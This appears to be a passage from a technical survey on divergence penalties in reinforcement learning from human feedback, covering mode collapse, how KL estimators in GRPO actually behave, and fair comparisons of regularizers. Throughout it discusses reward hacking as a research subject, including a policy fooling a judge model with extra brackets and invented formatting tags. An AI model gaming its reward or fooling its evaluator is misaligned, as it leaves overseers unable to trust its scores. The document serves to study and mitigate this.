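Huang, Xu and Li (October 2026) prove a similar result about solution methods in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. They group a model's attempts into strategies by whether training updates affect them in the same way. They show that under a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty of fixed strength, a large enough reward gap puts nearly all the probability on the best strategy.

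For forward KL, this follows from the formula π = β·π_ref/(λ − r). Since λ exceeds the highest reward, every strategy whose reward is at least Δ below the best has λ − r > Δ, and the total probability of these strategies is less than β/Δ. For example, if π_ref uses two strategies equally often, their rewards differ by 0.1, and β = 0.01, the weaker strategy has a probability of 5% under forward KL and 0.005% under reverse KL. Forward KL therefore slows the collapse considerably at equal β but doesn't prevent it.

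The theorem treats a strategy's reward as fixed, which may overstate the problem. If the two strategies succeed 90% and 80% of the time, a policy can also learn to avoid the failed attempts within each. At small β, the reverse KL optimum over individual responses would then split correct answers 53 to 47 between the strategies. In the paper's experiments, however, accuracy eventually collapsed under all five standard training recipes, including GRPO with KL and with Jensen–Shannon penalties. Prompting the model with different solution methods and balancing its progress on them prevented the collapse.

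Other evidence suggests that a reverse KL penalty can preserve more diversity than no penalty. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, trained a one-layer model to find paths through a graph. Without a penalty, the model kept losing diversity even after its training accuracy reached 100%. A reverse KL penalty preserved more diversity but reduced accuracy somewhat. Dierking and colleagues likewise found that a weaker KL penalty made models harder to steer toward the opposing side.

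### Expected reward as the cause

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the reward term itself. They consider a policy that chooses among outcomes with a softmax, the standard way of turning scores into probabilities. Under gradient ascent on expected reward, the ratio between two outcomes changes at the rate

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j,

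where a is an outcome's reward minus the current average. Each outcome's update is multiplied by its own probability, so if two outcomes are equally good, the more common one gains faster.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 20% of the time, a second correct answer 10% of the time, and a wrong answer 70% of the time. Solving the equations exactly gives the following.

| Accuracy | Ratio of the two correct answers |
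|---|---|
| 30% (start) | 2 to 1 |
| 90% | 5 to 1 |
| 99% | 14 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 43 to 1 |

Expected reward doesn't depend on how the policy divides its probability between the two correct answers, so the imbalance comes from the path of training. The imbalance grows ever more slowly, because the advantage of a correct answer shrinks as errors disappear. The theorem from Sinha and colleagues applies to the objective without a penalty, although they describe the collapse as inevitable under any regularization. With a reverse KL penalty, the optimum keeps the original ratio of 2 to 1, though training at a small β may approach it very slowly.

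One proposal is to divide each outcome's reward by its probability, which cancels the multiplier and leads to probabilities proportional to reward. The method estimates each probability from how often the outcome appears in a group of samples. On a small grid task with four equally good regions, the error relative to this target was 0.003, compared with 0.028 for GRPO.

Making probability proportional to reward suits tasks where poor outcomes receive almost no reward. If two good outcomes have a reward of 2 and a thousand poor ones have 0.1, the target gives the poor ones 96% of the probability. The correction could also make a learned reward easier to exploit. In a group of eight samples, it multiplies by eight the reward of any outcome that appears once, including a rare response that the reward model overrates.

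## Which divergence the training code enforces

DPO and its variants build the divergence into a loss that the code can compute exactly for each preference pair, but online reinforcement learning has to estimate the divergence from responses that the policy samples during training. Which divergence training enforces then depends on which estimator the code uses and whether it puts the estimate in the reward or in the loss. In one very common setup, the penalty labeled reverse KL is actually forward KL.

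### In the reward or in the loss

A sampled penalty averages some quantity k(y) over the policy's responses. A change to the policy alters both k and how often each response appears, so the gradient has two parts:

∇E_π[k] = E_π[∇k] + E_π[k·∇log π].

If the code adds k to the loss, automatic differentiation produces only the first part, because it can't differentiate through the sampling. If the code subtracts k from the reward, the policy gradient treats k as a fixed number and produces only the second part. Either way, one part is missing, and whether this matters depends on k.

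Three estimators are in common use. With u again the density ratio π/π_ref, they are

- K1 = log u,
- K2 = ½(log u)²,
- K3 = 1/u − 1 + log u.

*Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) discussed K1, K2 and K3 as ways to estimate the value of the KL. K1 averages to the reverse KL by definition but is noisy. K2 is less noisy when the policies are close, but slightly biased. K3 adds 1/u − 1 to K1. This term averages to zero under the policy, so K3 keeps the correct average, and it is usually less noisy than K1.

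An accurate estimate of the KL divergence can still have the wrong gradient. Tang and Munos (2025) worked out how each estimator behaves when used as a loss in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*.

*K1.* Its gradient is ∇log π, which averages to zero because the probabilities always sum to one. The penalty adds noise and nothing else.

The gradient of K2 is log u·∇log π, which is also the second part of the formula for K1. The first part is zero for K1, so K2's gradient averages to the full reverse KL gradient, even though K2 is a biased estimator of the KL value.

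The gradient of K3 is (1 − 1/u)·∇log π, where u = π/π_ref. The first term, ∇log π, averages to zero over the policy's samples. Weighting those samples by 1/u gives an average over π_ref, so the second term becomes −E_ref[∇log π], which is the gradient of forward KL. GRPO uses K3.

Tang and Munos call the regularization from K3 incidental. Multiplying K3's added term, 1/u − 1, by any constant λ leaves the estimator's average value unchanged but multiplies the gradient by λ.

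### Checking with two responses

Suppose π_ref assigns responses A and B a probability of 50% each, and the policy has moved to 90% and 10%. The table gives the derivative of each penalty with respect to the log-odds of A. A positive derivative means the penalty lowers A's probability, back toward π_ref.

| Estimator | Average value | Derivative, in the loss | Derivative, in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
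| K1 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.198 |
| K2 | 0.285 | 0.198 | −0.101 |
| K3 | 0.368 | 0.400 | −0.202 |
| *Exact reverse KL* | 0.368 | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| *Exact forward KL* | 0.511 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

K1 in the reward and K2 in the loss both give the correct gradient, that of the reverse KL. K3 in the reward pushes the policy further from π_ref. The policy gives B one fifth as often as π_ref does, so K3 subtracts 2.39β from the reward for B but only 0.14β for A. The policy therefore learns to give B less often, when it should give B more often. In general, K3 in the reward yields the reverse KL gradient minus the forward KL gradient.

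Here, k3 in the loss pulls about twice as hard as reverse KL. But its gradient is that of forward KL, which, as shown earlier, barely penalizes moving probability onto a very rare response. With a learned reward, GRPO's penalty is therefore much weaker than reverse KL against the very rare responses that reward hacking favors.

DeepSeek (2025), which developed GRPO, changed the K3 estimator for its V3.2 model because K3 had made training unstable. When a token is a hundred times less likely under π than under π_ref, its gradient has a weight of −99 under K3, compared with −4.6 under reverse KL. DeepSeek multiplies K3 by π/π_old, where π_old is the slightly older policy that generated the samples. Differentiating this ratio as well restores the term that K3's gradient leaves out. When the samples come from the current policy, the gradient for each token becomes log u·∇log π, the same as K2's,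 so the correction also changes the penalty from forward to reverse KL.

### Tokens and whole responses

Most implementations compute the penalty for each token and add up the results. Write ρ_t for the density ratio of token t given the tokens before it, so that log u is the sum of the log ρ_t. The full reverse KL gradient is

E_π[Σ_t (Σ_{s≥t} log ρ_s)·∇log π(y_t)],

where π(y_t) is the token's probability given the text so far. Each token's weight includes the log-ratios of all later tokens, because an early choice affects which later choices the policy faces. A sum of token-level losses keeps only log ρ_t, even if it uses K2.

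Suppose a response can open in two ways, each with probability 50% under both the policy and π_ref. The KL over the remaining tokens is 2 nats after the first opening and zero after the second. The KL for whole responses is then 1 nat, and its derivative with respect to the log-odds of the first opening is 0.5, so the full penalty discourages that opening. The token-level loss has a derivative of zero with respect to the same log-odds, because both policies give the opening the same probability. It therefore reduces the drift in the later tokens without making the opening that leads to them less likely. Similarly, the action penalties studied by Laidlaw and colleagues don't account for changes in the states a policy visits.

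K3 as a token-level loss is even further from a standard divergence, because it penalizes the forward KL of each next token given text sampled from the policy. A true forward KL would use text sampled from π_ref. The forward KL optimum derived earlier is therefore exact for GRPO only when responses are one token long.

The missing terms matter when the policies are far apart. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing reverse KL on mathematics prompts. With K3 in the loss, training made little progress. A token-level loss with the correct gradient reduced the KL, and the full gradient reduced it faster, especially when its noise was reduced.

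In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) argue for the token-level version anyway. They find that in long reasoning, penalizing each token for everything that follows, as the full gradient does, doesn't help when rewards are reliable. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine. WARP, a method with a full-response penalty, averaged 10.6% across seven datasets, compared with 31.2% for GRPO. Their own token-level method, whose reference policy slowly follows the trained one, scored 34.8%. WARP differs from GRPO in more than its penalty, so the 20-point gap between them can't all be due to the missing terms.

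Noise in the estimate may matter as much as which divergence is enforced. Zhang and Ba replaced the K3 estimator with a forward KL computed exactly over the most likely next tokens, plus one sampled token to represent the rest. Accuracy rose from 34.8% to 42.3%, although both versions estimate the same token-level forward KL gradient.

### A complication in GRPO

Putting K1 in the reward gives the right gradient, but GRPO then divides each reward's deviation from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If all eight responses to a prompt are correct, their rewards differ only through the penalty. The division then cancels the penalty coefficient β, so even an arbitrarily small penalty produces full-size updates.

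*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is general. For pass-or-fail rewards with success rate p, GRPO's normalization amounts to maximizing 2·arcsin(√p) instead of p. A penalty inside the reward passes through the same nonlinear function and no longer acts as a separate KL term. Their method normalizes the task reward alone, then subtracts β times the sum of the current and later log-ratios from each token's weight. In their main large-model experiment on mathematics, it improved success within 16 attempts, with higher entropy and less drift than penalties in the loss.

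### Experiments with four combinations

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested K1 and K3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH dataset with β of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, using fresh samples and an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They also trained Qwen3-4B on arithmetic puzzles and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH asynchronously, with samples from a policy several updates old.

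| Estimator and position | Expected gradient with fresh samples | Training with fresh samples | Asynchronous training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1, reward | Reverse KL | Stable | Stable |
| K1, loss | Zero | Unstable at some β for Qwen, and at every β except 0.1 for Llama | Unstable |
| K3, reward | Reverse KL minus token-level forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β | Unstable |
| K3, loss | Token-level forward KL | Stable | Stable |

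The results fit the derivations well. K1 in the loss should behave like no penalty plus noise, and it performed about the same as no penalty where training stayed stable. In the asynchronous runs, training was unstable both with K1 in the loss and with no penalty, so the two working penalties helped.

K1 in the reward also produced more accurate models than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen's relative gain in accuracy was 6.2% on two mathematics tests and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's gains were 15.9% and 3.7%.

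It is less clear that the direction of the KL caused these gains. A smaller β worked better for both penalties, and in a separate experiment on predicting what programs do, training without a penalty worked best. At the same β, K1 in the reward can be a weaker penalty, which alone would give it an advantage. Shah and colleagues also put K3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient, and this also beat K3 in the loss alone. But this combination has the same expected gradient as K1 in the reward, and so the same strength, so the result can't show whether strength or direction caused the gains. All the rewards came from automatic checks of the answers, so the experiments don't show which penalty better prevents a policy from exploiting a learned reward.

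### Why other divergences are harder

Reverse KL is unusual in that subtracting its sampled value, scaled by β, from the reward enforces the correct penalty. Go and colleagues' formula gives β·f′(u) as the correct amount to subtract for an f-divergence, whereas the sampled value of the divergence is f(u)/u. For reverse KL, f′(u) is log u + 1 and f(u)/u is log u, and the constant makes no difference. For other divergences, the two expressions can be very different.

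When Wang and colleagues subtracted sampled values of forward KL and Jensen–Shannon from PPO's reward, training became unstable, which they attributed to the penalties' wide range. For a response a hundred times rarer than under π_ref, the penalty is 460β under forward KL, 64β under Jensen–Shannon and −4.6β under reverse KL. Such a wide range makes it hard for PPO's value function, a network that predicts future reward, to learn. Even with a perfect value function, the gradient would still be wrong. In the two-response example, putting the penalty in the reward gives a derivative of −0.75 for forward KL, where the correct value is 0.40, and −0.13 for Jensen–Shannon, where the correct value is 0.12. Both have the wrong sign, so they push the policy away from π_ref. In Wang and colleagues' movie-review experiment, moving the penalties to the loss gave higher reward at the same divergence.

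For chi-squared, subtracting βu from the reward gives a gradient with the right sign but half the correct size, and doubling β corrects this. The remaining problem is that u is a product of per-token probability ratios, so it can become very large. If each of 200 tokens is 1.1 times as likely as under π_ref, u is about 190 million, while log u is only 19.

In the earlier example with 500 shifted word choices, the log-ratio averages 10 with a standard deviation of 4.4, so a few hundred samples estimate the KL well. But the average of u is about 330 million, and roughly half of it comes from fewer than one in 70,000 of the policy's responses. An ordinary batch almost always misses those responses and underestimates the divergence, while a batch that includes one produces an enormous update. K3 has the same weakness when computed on whole responses, since it contains 1/u. *Principled RL for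 Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that K3 made training unstable in this setting, but training with K2 remained stable.

Clipping u limits the noise, but its effect depends on whether the penalty is in the reward or the loss. If the penalty is in the reward and the code caps u at 100, a response with a ratio of ten million still loses 100β of reward. If the penalty is in the loss, the capped term is constant and has no gradient, so the penalty does nothing to reduce that ratio.

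Penalizing the chi-squared divergence of each next token also avoids the huge products, and a program can compute that divergence exactly, but this penalty gives up most of the protection against reward errors. Suppose a bad response has nine tokens, each with probability 10% under π_ref, and training raises each to 60%. The response's probability rises from 10⁻⁹ to 1%. The response-level chi-squared divergence is then over 100,000, but the token-level divergences add up to only 6.9 on average. The bound on reward errors from the start of the discussion depends on the response-level divergence.

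### Baselines that were not reverse KL

The original GRPO puts K3 in the loss, so results for "GRPO with a KL penalty" usually come from training with a token-level forward KL. Tang and Munos found similar problems in the open-source libraries TRL and Open Instruct. In other libraries the choice is a setting. VeRL, for example, has separate options for the estimator and for putting the penalty in the reward, so experiments in two papers may use different divergences even with the same library and β.

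This problem may also affect the comparison by Wang and colleagues. For PPO with the penalty in the loss, they describe a low-noise estimator that reduces to K3 for reverse KL. If their code differentiated that estimator on sampled responses, the PPO baseline they labeled reverse KL followed the forward KL gradient. Their f-DPO results wouldn't be affected, because those losses contain no sampled divergence.

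Older RLHF experiments mostly enforced the reverse KL penalty they reported. Stiennon et al. and the InstructGPT team used K1 in the reward with PPO, so the overoptimization that Stiennon et al. observed occurred under a true reverse KL penalty. The enforced divergence is in doubt mainly in recent work with GRPO, where an apparent advantage of forward over reverse KL may come from comparing two versions of forward KL.

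## Comparisons with a well-tuned reverse KL penalty

Even when the code enforces the intended divergence, a new penalty can look better than reverse KL because its developers tuned it more carefully, because the optimizer also changed, or because the graph measures distance in a way that favors the new penalty.

### What a fair comparison requires

The same β gives a different penalty strength under each divergence, so each method needs its own β sweep. The sweep should be wide enough for quality to fall at both ends; otherwise, the best β may lie outside it. A comparison should also include a run with no penalty, stopped at its best checkpoint, because early stopping also limits the distance from π_ref.

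A fair comparison gives each method the same training and tuning budgets. Suppose a method works equally well at every setting, and each measured win rate has a standard error of two points. On average, the best of two settings will then look about 1.1 points better than it really is, and the best of ten about 3.1 points better. Testing the chosen setting again on new prompts removes this bias.

The judge must be separate from the proxy, or a policy that exploits the proxy will score well. The comparison also needs several random seeds, ideally with a newly trained reward model for each, because reward models can make different errors.

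Comparing full reward–divergence frontiers is more informative than comparing one trained model per method, but the choice of divergence can favor one method. The reverse KL optimum π_β has the highest proxy reward of any policy with the same reverse KL, because a policy with more reward at that KL would score higher on the objective that π_β maximizes. So on a graph of proxy reward against reverse KL, no other penalty can beat an exactly optimized reverse KL penalty, however well that other penalty protects true reward.

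In the earlier example with three responses, the best chi-squared optimum has a reverse KL of 0.69 nats. The table compares it with the reverse KL optimum at the same distance.

| Penalty | Reverse KL | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Chi-squared | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

Plotting true reward instead of proxy reward shows the difference between the methods. KL can still be a misleading measure of distance, because harmless changes of wording can increase it. Each method's peak true reward doesn't depend on how distance is measured, so it is the safest number to compare.

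### Why the choice matters little near the reference

For small changes, every smooth f-divergence is nearly a multiple of chi-squared. Expand f around u = 1:

f(u) ≈ f(1) + f′(1)·(u − 1) + ½·f″(1)·(u − 1)².

The first term is zero by definition. The second averages to zero, because density ratios average 1 under π_ref. What remains is

D_f(π, π_ref) ≈ ½·f″(1)·χ²(π, π_ref).

The optimal policies agree in the same way. At the optimum, as shown earlier, r equals β·f′(u) plus a constant for the prompt. Expanding f′ around 1 gives

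u ≈ 1 + (r − r̄)/(β·f″(1)),

where r̄ is the average reward under π_ref. Two penalties with the same value of β·f″(1) therefore have the same optimum to first order.

For reverse KL, forward KL and the α family, f″(1) is 1. For chi-squared it is 2, and for Jensen–Shannon, as defined earlier, it is ½. To match reverse KL at some β, one should use chi-squared at β/2 and Jensen–Shannon at 2β. (Total variation has a kink at u = 1, so the expansion doesn't apply to it.)

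The next table shows the probability the exact optimum gives to the overrated response in the three-response example after this rescaling. That response has a reference probability of 2%.

| β | Chi-squared at β/2 | Reverse KL at β | Jensen–Shannon at 2β | Forward KL at β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| 0.2 | 4.9% | 7.5% | 17% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 7.8% | 21% | 65% | 64% |

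At β = 1, the four penalties give nearly the same results, but true quality barely improves, from 0.74 to about 0.76. At β = 0.1, reverse KL makes the response 10 times more likely than it is under π_ref, while chi-squared makes it 4 times more likely and forward KL 32 times.

The divergences also require similar reward advantages for small changes. To become 10% more likely while another response stays at u = 1, a response needs a reward advantage of 0.095β under reverse KL, 0.091β under forward KL and 0.1β under the rescaled chi-squared. The wide gaps described earlier appear only for much larger increases.

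### A small KL is not enough

The expansion requires density ratios close to 1, and a small average KL doesn't guarantee that. In the earlier example where training moved 1% of the probability onto a very rare response, the reverse KL was only 0.15 nats. Forward KL was 0.01 and half the chi-squared divergence was 50,000, though both would be about 0.15 if the expansion held.

Long responses are a partial exception. In the earlier example with 500 shifted word choices, whole responses have density ratios far from 1, yet reverse KL is 10.1 nats and forward KL is 10.2. The two KLs are close on each choice, and both add up over the choices, so they are also close on the whole response. The chi-squared divergence doesn't add up this way, so it is far larger than either KL.

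The direction of the KL should matter little when training makes small changes to the probabilities of many tokens. It matters more when training makes a few rare responses much more likely, which can happen when the policy learns to exploit the reward. A benchmark on which no method exploits the reward would therefore show little of the difference between the two directions.

### Experiments that found little difference

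The best-known evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. The paper trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 comparisons labeled by this model. This setup made it easy to measure true reward throughout training.

For reinforcement learning, they found that true reward followed

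R = d·(a − b·log d), with d = √KL(π‖π_ref),

where a and b depend on the proxy. According to this formula, true reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level when the KL is 7.4 times as large as at the peak.

Gao and colleagues varied the strength of a reverse KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence, a stronger penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably raise the true reward. The penalty only made the true reward level off earlier, so they compared it to early stopping. They used no penalty in their other experiments.

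This result makes it harder to show that a new penalty helps, because stopping early without a penalty may do as well as using a tuned KL penalty. But the result comes from one setup, and Gao and colleagues warned that it could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They also did not test other divergences. PPO itself limits how far each update can move the policy, so training without a KL penalty still had some regularization.

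They also warned against using KL to compare different optimization methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, yet it reached a higher peak in true reward.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO-style methods when GPT-4 win rates replace true reward. The formula fit with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Correcting for length changed the frontier between win rate and KL but did not reduce overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

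Tang and Munos provide more direct evidence about the direction of the KL. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems, rewarding answers that matched the correct one. They compared a penalty that had the reverse KL gradient with K3 in the loss, which had the forward KL gradient. At several values of β, the two penalties gave similar curves of reward against KL. Tang and Munos suggest that this is because the policies stayed close to π_ref, where the two divergences are nearly equal, and that the results might differ with longer training.

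The example with 500 word choices supports their explanation. However, they measured training reward, and the answers were easy to check, so the experiment doesn't show which penalty better prevents a policy from exploiting a learned reward. Stronger penalties gave more training reward at the same KL, just as they gave more proxy reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

### How much the optimizer matters

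The optimizer can change the result even when the divergence stays the same. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, compared PPO with a method that maximizes the same reverse KL objective in a different way. Their method, KLQ, estimates the future reward of each possible next token and writes the estimate as

Q = β·log(π/π_ref) + V,

where V is a learned value for the text so far. Fitting Q by squared error therefore also trains the policy.

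"KL-Regularised Q-Learning" compared KLQ with PPO by training Pythia-1B models on Reddit summaries and Anthropic HH at a range of penalty strengths. The two methods' curves of proxy reward against KL were nearly identical, apart from noise, but GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's responses at every strength on both datasets.

If that preference is real, a higher win rate attributed to a new divergence could instead come from a change in the optimizer, and a reader couldn't tell which from a graph of proxy reward. But the evidence is weak. Brown and colleagues gave the judge only 32 prompts per dataset, so each win rate has a standard error of about nine points, and they ran few repeats. PPO used default settings that other developers had tuned for it, which somewhat strengthens the case for KLQ.

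### Forward KL toward a recent policy

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, report a clear difference between forward and reverse KL, but not in the penalty toward π_ref. Their method, Dual-PPO, maximizes

E[A] − β·(α·KL(π‖π_ref) + (1 − α)·KL(π‖π_t)),

where A is a response's advantage over the average reward, π_t is the recent policy that generated the samples, and α divides the penalty between the two references. The second KL keeps each update small.

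He and colleagues replaced only the second term with forward KL, KL(π_t‖π), and trained Qwen2-7B to be helpful, using three seeds. Forward KL made training steadier but lowered the final reward. They conclude that its mass-covering behavior makes the policy too cautious.

That explanation is doubtful. The policy makes only a few gradient updates before π_t changes, so it should stay close to π_t, where the two KLs nearly agree. The paper's formula also subtracts sampled values of forward KL from the reward. For small changes, this gives a gradient with the wrong sign, as in the earlier two-response example. The difference in reward may therefore come from the implementation.

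Their comparison of Dual-PPO with ordinary PPO raises a tuning problem. Each round's optimum is proportional to π_ref^α·π_t^(1−α)·exp(r/β). If training repeats this until the policy stops changing, the result is

π ∝ π_ref·exp(r/(αβ)),

which is the ordinary reverse KL optimum at strength αβ. Dual-PPO used α = 0.3 and β = 0.02, for an eventual strength of 0.006. The search for PPO covered only values from 0.01 to 0.1. Dual-PPO also had a learning rate three times as high. It won 58.5% of direct comparisons with PPO, but a weaker penalty and faster learning could explain some of that lead.

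Their main method, DAR, uses the same objective in a supervised loss. Its frontier has a different problem, because the horizontal axis shows the weighted sum of the two KLs for DAR but the ordinary KL for the baselines. With α = 0.1 and a policy close to π_t, the weighted sum is about a tenth of the KL from π_ref. DAR's curve would therefore sit far to the left even if its policies were no closer to π_ref than the baselines' policies. DAR's higher peaks on summaries and helpfulness are better evidence for the method because they don't depend on this axis.

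### Gradient regularization

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested a replacement that doesn't measure distance from π_ref at all. It maximizes

E[r] − γ·‖∇E[r]‖²,

where the gradient is with respect to the model's weights and γ sets the strength. The penalty favors flat maxima, where small changes to the weights barely change the reward.

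The argument assumes that the true reward changes smoothly between similar responses. Suppose that for pairs of similar responses, the true reward differs by at most m, and that a share P of the policy's pairs are similar but have proxy rewards that differ by more than K, with K > m. The proxy must then misjudge those pairs, and its Bradley–Terry loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

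2·(σ(K) − σ(m))²·P.

With m = 0.5, K = 2 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.013. The argument that flat maxima lead to fewer such pairs assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, so it doesn't directly cover language models. The penalty also can't prevent flat errors. For example, a reward model could slightly overrate every long answer without having any sharp peaks.

Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano provided the preference labels and later judged the trained models against reference answers. The judge was therefore separate from the learned reward model, but it had also supplied that model's labels. The table gives win rates for the best setting of each method.

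| Regularization | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Reference resets periodically replace π_ref with the current policy. All methods used early stopping, so the row with no penalty tests early stopping alone. Early stopping alone did clearly worse than the KL penalty at every size, unlike in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

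Gradient regularization's lead on the two smaller models doesn't come from extra tuning, since the search covered three values of its γ and five of the KL penalty's β. Its lead is largest at 3B, but that result is less certain because the search tried only two values of β and one of γ.

They also repeated the whole process for the 1.5B model, including supervised fine-tuning and the reward model.

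| Regularization | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 25.1% | 27.6% | 38.5% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 22.3% | 27.1% | 42.4% |
| Gradient regularization | 28.3% | 29.2% | 40.2% |

Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty in all three runs, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Results with the KL penalty alone varied by 13 points between runs, so comparing methods across different reward models would have been nearly useless. Resets did best in the third run, which had the most accurate reward model.

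The experiment's main weakness is its baseline. The KL penalty was in the loss and used the standard estimate from the TRL library, so it probably enforced a token-level forward KL. Gradient regularization beat a fairly well-tuned version of the penalty many developers use, but a true reverse KL penalty might have done better.

### Why resets may help

Reference resets gave larger gains when Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. For Pythia 1B, resets raised the win rate against the reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, although the ordinary penalty had been tuned over six values of β. Resets also helped Pythia 2.8B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B, but not Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

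In theory, resetting the reference policy under reverse KL is equivalent to lowering β. Each round multiplies the policy by exp(r/β), so k rounds give the same optimum as one round at strength β/k. But Ackermann and colleagues found that neither a smaller β from the start nor a gradually falling β matched the resets. They attribute the gain to flatter maxima and observed that the gradient shrank late in each round.

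The type of KL is another possible explanation. If the penalty is really forward KL, k rounds don't give the same optimum as one round at β/k. Each round makes only a small change, and forward KL behaves like reverse KL for small changes, so many rounds approach the reverse KL optimum.

In the three-response example, one round of forward KL at β = 0.1 gives the overrated response 64% of the probability. Five rounds at β = 0.5 give it 33%, closer to the 21% under reverse KL. Resets may therefore have reduced the difference between the intended penalty and the one in the code. Running the experiment with K1 in the reward would test this.

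### Is tolerance of bad settings a benefit?

Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) fits the same pattern. Huang and colleagues found that χPO and DPO performed almost equally well at their best settings but very differently at poor ones. χPO's tolerance of poor settings is more valuable when developers have trouble finding the best one.

The three-response example shows how much a poorly chosen β can reduce true quality. The first column of results uses the best β for each penalty, and the others use a β ten times smaller or larger than the best. True quality before training is 0.74.

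| Penalty | Best β | β ten times too small | β ten times too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Chi-squared | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The chi-squared penalty mostly protects against over-optimization. If β is too small, reverse KL leads to the worst possible policy, while chi-squared leaves the model only slightly worse than before training. If β is too large, both penalties lose nearly all the improvement.

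A method that fails gradually gives developers more time to notice a problem, which is useful because they can't easily measure true reward. They may also choose β on a small model and use it on a larger one, or may train longer than they did during tuning.

Tolerance matters less when developers can evaluate every candidate with a reliable judge, because they can discard the bad runs. A method can also be tolerant because it learns little at any setting, as the forward KL version of f-DPO seemed to do. An experiment could distinguish useful tolerance from weak learning by fixing a range of strengths in advance, matching them using β·f″(1), and reporting average and worst quality as well as the best.

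Better ways to detect reward hacking would also make tolerance less important. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model with a compressed internal representation, and reports that exploitative responses appear there as outliers from the original model's responses. It proposes using the share of outliers to choose settings and decide when to stop training. It also replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on distance in this representation. Both the outlier measure and the penalty would miss exploits that the representation doesn't capture.

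### What current recipes use

Published recipes differ on whether to keep a KL penalty. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the 2025 open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 were trained without one, while Kimi K2, from the same year, was trained with one. Developers have mostly removed the penalty when a program can check the answers, so that the model can move further from where it started. DeepSeek-V3.2's developers corrected the KL estimator instead of replacing the divergence.

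An experiment by Ackermann and colleagues suggests why the type of reward matters. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K and checked answers with either fixed rules or a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. The judge model was given the right answer, but a policy could still fool it with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The table gives accuracy on the test set.

| Regularization | 0.5B, rules | 1.5B, rules | 0.5B, judge model | 1.5B, judge model |
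|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When fixed rules assigned the reward, the KL penalty didn't help and lowered the smaller model's accuracy by eight points. When a judge model assigned the reward, training without a penalty ruined the larger model, and the KL penalty prevented most of the damage. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune β here, so the table doesn't show how well a KL penalty could have done. But it suggests that removing the penalty is much riskier when the policy can exploit flaws in whatever assigns the reward.
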